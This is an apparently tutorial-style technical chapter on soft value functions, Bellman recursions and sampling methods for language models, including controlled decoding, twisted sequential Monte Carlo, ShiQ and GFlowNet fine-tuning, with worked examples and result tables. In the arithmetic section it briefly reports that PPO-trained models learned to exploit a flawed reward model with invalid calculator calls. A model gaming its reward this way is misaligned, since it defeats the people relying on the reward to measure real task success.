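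Plotting this gap against the distance from the end helps locate the fault. A gap that is the same at every distance suggests wrong values at the final steps. A gap that grows steadily suggests bias in each backup, and its slope estimates that bias. In the example with two noisy actions, the slope would be 0.217 per step. The episodes must be newly generated by the current policy, because the replay memory may not contain the states where the errors occur.

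Even a gap of zero between predicted and actual returns shows only that the values describe the current policy. An agent that never tries the unknown action can predict its own returns perfectly. To detect this failure to explore, one can run the learner on DeepSea grids of increasing size $N$ and check whether the number of episodes it needs grows like $2^N$.

### Tracking value error during training

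The Bellman error is a reasonable way to track progress within one run but a poor way to choose between methods. To compare methods, one can check their Q-values against full returns on held-out episodes, or against exact values on a small version of the problem. The check should cover both the overall level and the differences between actions in the same state. It also helps to record how many next state-action pairs in the targets never occur in the data as starting points, because the Bellman equation does not constrain their values.

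A simple check is to track the largest Q-value in each batch. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, van Hasselt and colleagues treated anything above 100 as unrealistic. Soft values can be higher because each step can also add up to $\alpha\log|A|$ in entropy, so their limit is $(1+\alpha\log|A|)/(1-\gamma)$. For 18 actions, $\alpha=1$ and the same $\gamma$, that is 389.

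## Text generation as a tree of decisions

A language model writes a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The possible texts form a tree of prefixes, like that of the three-variable chain but much larger. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Transitions are deterministic and only one path leads to each text, so the recursion does not have to correct for merging paths or account for random transitions.

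The original model $p_0$ supplies the action prior. A uniform prior would be a poor choice, since almost every random string of tokens is gibberish. Suppose a reward $r(x)$ scores each finished text $x$. The target distribution is then

$$p(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}}{Z}.$$

The policy that samples from this target also maximises expected reward minus $\alpha$ times its KL divergence from $p_0$. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn et al., 2025) describes this as the usual objective for fine-tuning a language model on a reward.

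### The value of a prefix

The backward message of a prefix $y$ is the average of $e^{r(x)/\alpha}$ over the texts that the original model would write if it continued from $y$. Its logarithm gives the soft value:

$$V(y)=\alpha\log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0(\cdot\mid y)}\bigl[e^{r(x)/\alpha}\bigr].$$

For a finished text, $V(x)=r(x)$. Splitting the average by the next token $a$ gives the backward recursion,

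$$e^{V(y)/\alpha}=\sum_a p_0(a\mid y)\,e^{V(ya)/\alpha},$$

where $ya$ is the prefix with $a$ appended. No reward arrives before the end, so the soft Q-value of a token is the value of the prefix it produces. Bayes' rule gives the next-token rule:

$$\pi(a\mid y)=p_0(a\mid y)\,e^{(V(ya)-V(y))/\alpha}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text gives the target, with $\alpha\log Z$ as the value of the prompt, as on any tree.

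Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and they lead to prefixes with values 0 and 2. At $\alpha=1$, the message of the current prefix is $0.9+0.1\,e^2=1.639$ and its value is $\ln 1.639=0.494$. The new probabilities are $0.9/1.639=0.55$ and $0.739/1.639=0.45$. The average next value rises from 0.20 to 0.90, and subtracting the KL divergence from the original model, 0.41, gives the same value of 0.49. The second token would have a probability of 0.23 at $\alpha=2$ and 0.86 at $\alpha=0.5$.

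The recursion averages exponentials, which gave the gamble too high a value when the environment's transitions were random. In text generation this average is correct, because its randomness comes from later token choices, which the new policy controls.

### Why an exact sweep is impossible

With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are $10^{80}$ possible texts of twenty tokens. We can't reduce the number to consider by merging prefixes, because the model's next-token probabilities can depend on every earlier token.

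Sampling from the original model and keeping only good texts is exact but can be very slow. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, tried this on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for outputs that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding such rare outputs is useful for safety testing, but getting one could take hundreds of thousands of samples. Practical methods therefore learn an estimate of the messages.

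### Steering a frozen model

One can leave the language model unchanged and train a second network to score prefixes. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained such a scorer in two ways. One version regresses each prefix's score toward the reward of the finished text. The other, a bootstrapped version, regresses it toward the average score of all possible next prefixes, weighted by the original model's next-token probabilities, so it can learn from texts produced by any source.

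Both versions learn the plain average reward $\mathbb{E}[r]$ under the original model, without the exponential. This is an ordinary value function, like the messages in the method of Toussaint and colleagues. Multiplying $p_0$ by $e^{\mathbb{E}[r]/\alpha}$ solves a token-by-token version of the objective, which Mudgal and colleagues call more restrictive than the usual objective on whole texts. The resulting samples do not follow the target distribution above.

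The difference can be large at low temperatures. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the original model would succeed half the time after one token and a quarter of the time after another. At $\alpha=0.1$ the soft messages are about 11,014 and 5,507, so the next-token rule favours the first token by a factor of 2, while the average-reward rule favours it by a factor of $e^{2.5}\approx 12$. With a 0/1 reward, the scorer's output can be converted exactly to the soft message, which is $1+(e^{1/\alpha}-1)p$, where $p$ is the success probability.

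Mudgal and colleagues also used the scorer in blocks. The original model writes $K$ continuations of a fixed number of tokens, the decoder keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats. To test this they rewarded long replies to Reddit conversations, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for both the model and the scorer. With $K=6$, the block method reached about the same length and divergence from the original model as picking the best of 50 complete replies. (Both divergences are upper bounds computed from $K$.)

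Length is an easy reward to predict. When the reward was a model of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies, the block method clearly beat token-by-token steering but did not match choosing the best of $K$ complete replies. The bootstrapped scorer agreed with people's preferences on 63% of test pairs, versus 71% for the reward model it was trained on, so it had lost some of that model's information. The scorer also worked with a larger PaLM 2 model without retraining, although it had learned values averaged over the smaller model's continuations.

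### Particles guided by messages

Zhao and colleagues learn the exponentiated message itself, which they call a twist function, and use it to steer a population of partial texts, or particles. The algorithm extends each particle by one token, weights it by its new message divided by its old one, and resamples the population in proportion to these weights. In the example above, of 100 particles sampled from the original model, about 90 take the first token and 10 take the second. Their weights are $1/1.639=0.61$ and $7.389/1.639=4.51$, so resampling leaves about 55 and 45, the same split as the next-token rule.

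Particles can also pick their tokens directly by the next-token rule. If the messages are exact, all the weights are 1. If the messages are wrong, the weights correct part of the error, because the last step uses the real reward. On the toxic stories, sampling from the original model and weighting only at the end usually found no qualifying story. Resampling with learned messages found them, and choosing tokens by the learned messages needed orders of magnitude fewer particles.

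Their main comparison measured how close different training methods come to a target when each trained sampler writes a single text without resampling. They used GPT-2 Medium with the prompt "I bought this", and the target weighted each continuation by the probability a classifier assigned to its being a one-star product review. The table gives the KL divergence in both directions, where $q$ is the trained sampler and $p$ is the target.

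| Method | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, contrastive training | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Messages, soft Q-learning | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 |

Contrastive training raises the message on prefixes of texts drawn from the target, or from an approximation to it, and lowers it on prefixes that are likely under the current messages. The soft Q-learning version trains each log-message toward the value given by the backward recursion. PPO's results varied by ±0.31 and ±0.20, so the table doesn't show a clear difference between PPO and soft Q-learning. The ranking also depends on the task. On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is the quantity it minimises. On filling in missing text, the distributional policy gradient had the lowest KL divergence in both directions.

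These measurements need an estimate of $\log Z$, which no sweep can compute. The particle weights give a lower bound. Zhao and colleagues show that including one exact sample from the target among the particles also gives an upper bound, and that both bounds tighten as the number of particles grows. The two bounds extend the check at the root of a small tree to problems that cannot be solved exactly, as long as one exact sample is available.

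### Logits as soft Q-values

A language model's last layer produces one number, a logit, for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A soft-optimal policy is also a softmax of its Q-values. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the logits as Q-values and trains them by path consistency.

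They tested the method on writing a sentence that follows logically from a given one. The 50,000 training examples were deliberately poor, with an average entailment probability of 50% and more than two fifths below 20%. The reward was the sum of an entailment score, a GPT-2 fluency score and a measure of overlap with the given sentence. The fluency score works much like an action prior moved into the reward. The method gave a better trade-off between entailment and variety than imitating the data or using several policy gradient methods. It also beat its one-step version, which passed the reward back one token at a time.

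Guo and colleagues trained these models from scratch and noticed that fine-tuning a pretrained model this way was harder. Clavier and colleagues identify a cause. Adding a constant to all the logits after a prefix doesn't change the model's probabilities, so pretraining leaves that constant arbitrary, but the soft Bellman equation requires a particular one. For example, when the reward is always zero, the original model is already optimal. But if the log-sum-exp of its logits is $\log 10$ at one prefix and $\log 2$ at the next, the difference of 1.61 counts as an error in the loss, so training changes the model anyway.

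Their method, ShiQ, removes this mismatch by measuring logits relative to the original model's. If $v(y)$ is the log-sum-exp of the trained logits after $y$ and $v_0(y)$ that of the original ones, then at the optimum

$$V(y)=\alpha\,[v(y)-v_0(y)]=r(x)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(\text{rest of }x\mid y)}{p_0(\text{rest of }x\mid y)}$$

for every text $x$ that begins with $y$. In the two-token example, the second token gives $2-\log(0.45/0.1)$ and the first gives $0-\log(0.55/0.9)$, and both equal 0.49. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all the prefixes of a recorded text. The final reward therefore reaches every prefix in one update, and the texts can come from any source. A target network would mean keeping a third large model in memory, and ShiQ does without one.

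The clearest test used a maze instead of text, a $5\times5$ grid where an agent could earn 4 at an intermediate square and 3 at the goal. ShiQ learned to collect both rewards. Two methods that learn from pairs of better and worse trajectories, one of them direct preference optimisation (DPO), did not exploit the intermediate reward. The training data included trajectories from the optimal policy, so the test measured learning from intermediate rewards, not exploration. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, ShiQ did about as well as the stronger of the two pairwise methods on single replies. It did better on a benchmark where the model calls software functions over several turns and receives a reward at each turn.

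Later work sums the Bellman errors over a whole text before squaring. Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, builds on such a loss by Yuan and colleagues:

$$\Bigl(v(\text{prompt})-\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}+\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p_0(x)}\Bigr)^2.$$

This is the trajectory balance condition of GFlowNets, with the log-sum-exp at the prompt in place of $\log Z$. Li modifies this by subtracting from each text's error the average error of other texts for the same prompt. The term $v(\text{prompt})$ is the same for all of them and cancels, so most of the training signal no longer depends on a good estimate of $\log Z$. Li tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 16 attempts, the model solved 84% of the puzzles, compared with 74% for a policy gradient method that also compares answers within a group,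 and 76% for imitation of worked solutions. With a single attempt it solved 56%, or 64% after Li also relabelled failed attempts as correct solutions for the number they had reached.

### Fine-tuning to match a distribution

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) fine-tunes language models as GFlowNets to sample hidden text, such as the reasoning between a question and its answer. The training objective is to sample each piece of reasoning in proportion to the probability that the original model assigns to the question, reasoning and answer together.

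The learned message is the flow through a prefix, but no separate network stores it. The model may stop after any prefix $z$, and stopping there has a known weight $R(z)$. In a correct sampler the probability of stopping is $R(z)$ divided by the total flow $F(z)$, so

$$F(z)=\frac{R(z)}{\pi(\text{stop}\mid z)}.$$

If stopping has weight 2 and the model stops with probability 0.25, the flow through the prefix is 8. Training compares the flows at every pair of positions in a text. On sequences, this is the same as path consistency learning.

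Hu and colleagues tested how this differs from maximising reward by asking GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for random integers between 0 and 100. The original model's output distribution had a KL divergence of 3.37 from uniform. PPO taught the model to write valid numbers but left their distribution badly skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward and nothing pushed the model toward the rarer ones. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to about 0.0001.

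In the arithmetic test, the same model solved sums step by step with a calculator that accepts only two numbers at a time. Training used 50 worked solutions and 1,000 questions with answers, all involving three or four numbers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| Imitation of the worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
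| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |

PPO's solutions scored highly under the reward but were often not valid calculator calls. The reward came from a language model that could not distinguish good reasoning from bad, and PPO learned to produce texts that exploited this. Part of the gap between PPO and the GFlowNet comes from the objective, because this version of PPO was trained to maximize reward, while the GFlowNet spread its probability over all the plausible solutions. When Zhao and colleagues gave PPO a distribution to match, the gap was much smaller. *FlowRL* (2025) has since applied flow-based distribution matching to the training of reasoning models.

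### Why most training uses policy gradients

The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the limited use of value-based methods to the number of possible outputs, which is too large for a table or network to evaluate each one. This is less of a problem when choosing a single token, because a language model already computes a number for every token in its vocabulary.

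The practical reasons that Clavier and colleagues give are stronger. A policy gradient can start from the pretrained model as it is, while a Bellman loss needs the shift described above. Standard Q-learning also keeps extra networks, each of which would be as large as a language model. One-step backups are slow to carry a final reward back through a long answer.

A learned value also has to track the policy as it changes, and *TPPO* (2026) reports that the value networks, or critics, used with PPO have difficulty doing so. *Le Critique* (2026) advises against relying on bootstrapped values in language model training because they bias the policy, and trains its critic only on final rewards. A baseline averaged over several answers does not require a critic.

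The two approaches are closely related, as Schulman and colleagues showed for soft Q-learning. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the next-token rule, under which $\alpha\log(\pi/p_0)$ for each token equals the change in soft value. The method trains the log-ratio toward an estimate of that change under the current policy, and the paper proves that the two match everywhere only if the policy is optimal. On fresh samples, the gradient of the loss is exactly the policy gradient. A version for whole answers needs no critic, and the paper reports better results than existing methods on mathematics and programming.

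Old samples are harder to use. Do and colleagues reweight each recorded answer by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it, a step that path consistency does not need. If the ratio is 0.99 for each token, a 1,000-token answer has a weight of about 0.00004.

### What a value for each token would add

Methods that score whole answers push every token in a good answer in the same direction. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of solving a problem, makes a mistake that lowers the chance to 10%, corrects the mistake, which raises the chance to 90%, and finishes with the right answer. A whole-answer method with an average-reward baseline gives every token the same credit, $1-0.5=0.5$, including the tokens of the mistake. Crediting each step with the change in value, which here is the chance of success, gives −0.4 to the mistake, +0.8 to the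 correction and +0.1 to the ending, which add up to the same 0.5.

The next-token rule also specifies how much to change each probability. If the target is the original model conditioned on success, and the chances above are those of the original model, the rule multiplies the probability of the mistake by $0.1/0.5=0.2$, that of the correction by 9 and that of the ending by about 1.11. The product of these factors is 2, which is how much conditioning on success multiplies the probability of any correct answer.

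Such values would also give a baseline even when the model writes only one answer per question, as *Le Critique* points out. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that the average reward of eight answers was a poor estimate of the value at later points in an answer, and that training with values needed fewer samples. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* gives its value model several other answers to the same problem, with their rewards, and this method outperforms training without a value model. A separate critic may not always be necessary, since *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) recovered information about value from the policy's own internal states.

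It is less clear how much is left to gain. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) presents evidence that training on whole answers already assigns some credit to individual tokens, and that the gap in value between the tokens it favours and those it suppresses widens with each update. The paper measures a token's value against the alternatives at the same point. This can differ a lot from the usual advantage, which compares the token with an average that includes the token itself. If a token has probability 0.9 and leads to success 80% of the time, while the alternatives succeed 20% of the time, its advantage is 0.06 and its value over the alternatives is 0.6.

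Most of these critics estimate the expected reward under the current policy, which changes with every update. The soft value of a prefix is an average under the original model, which stays frozen, so the correct soft value does not change. But for a hard problem, the original model's successful continuations may be as rare as the toxic stories were, and a learner cannot estimate the message if its samples contain none.
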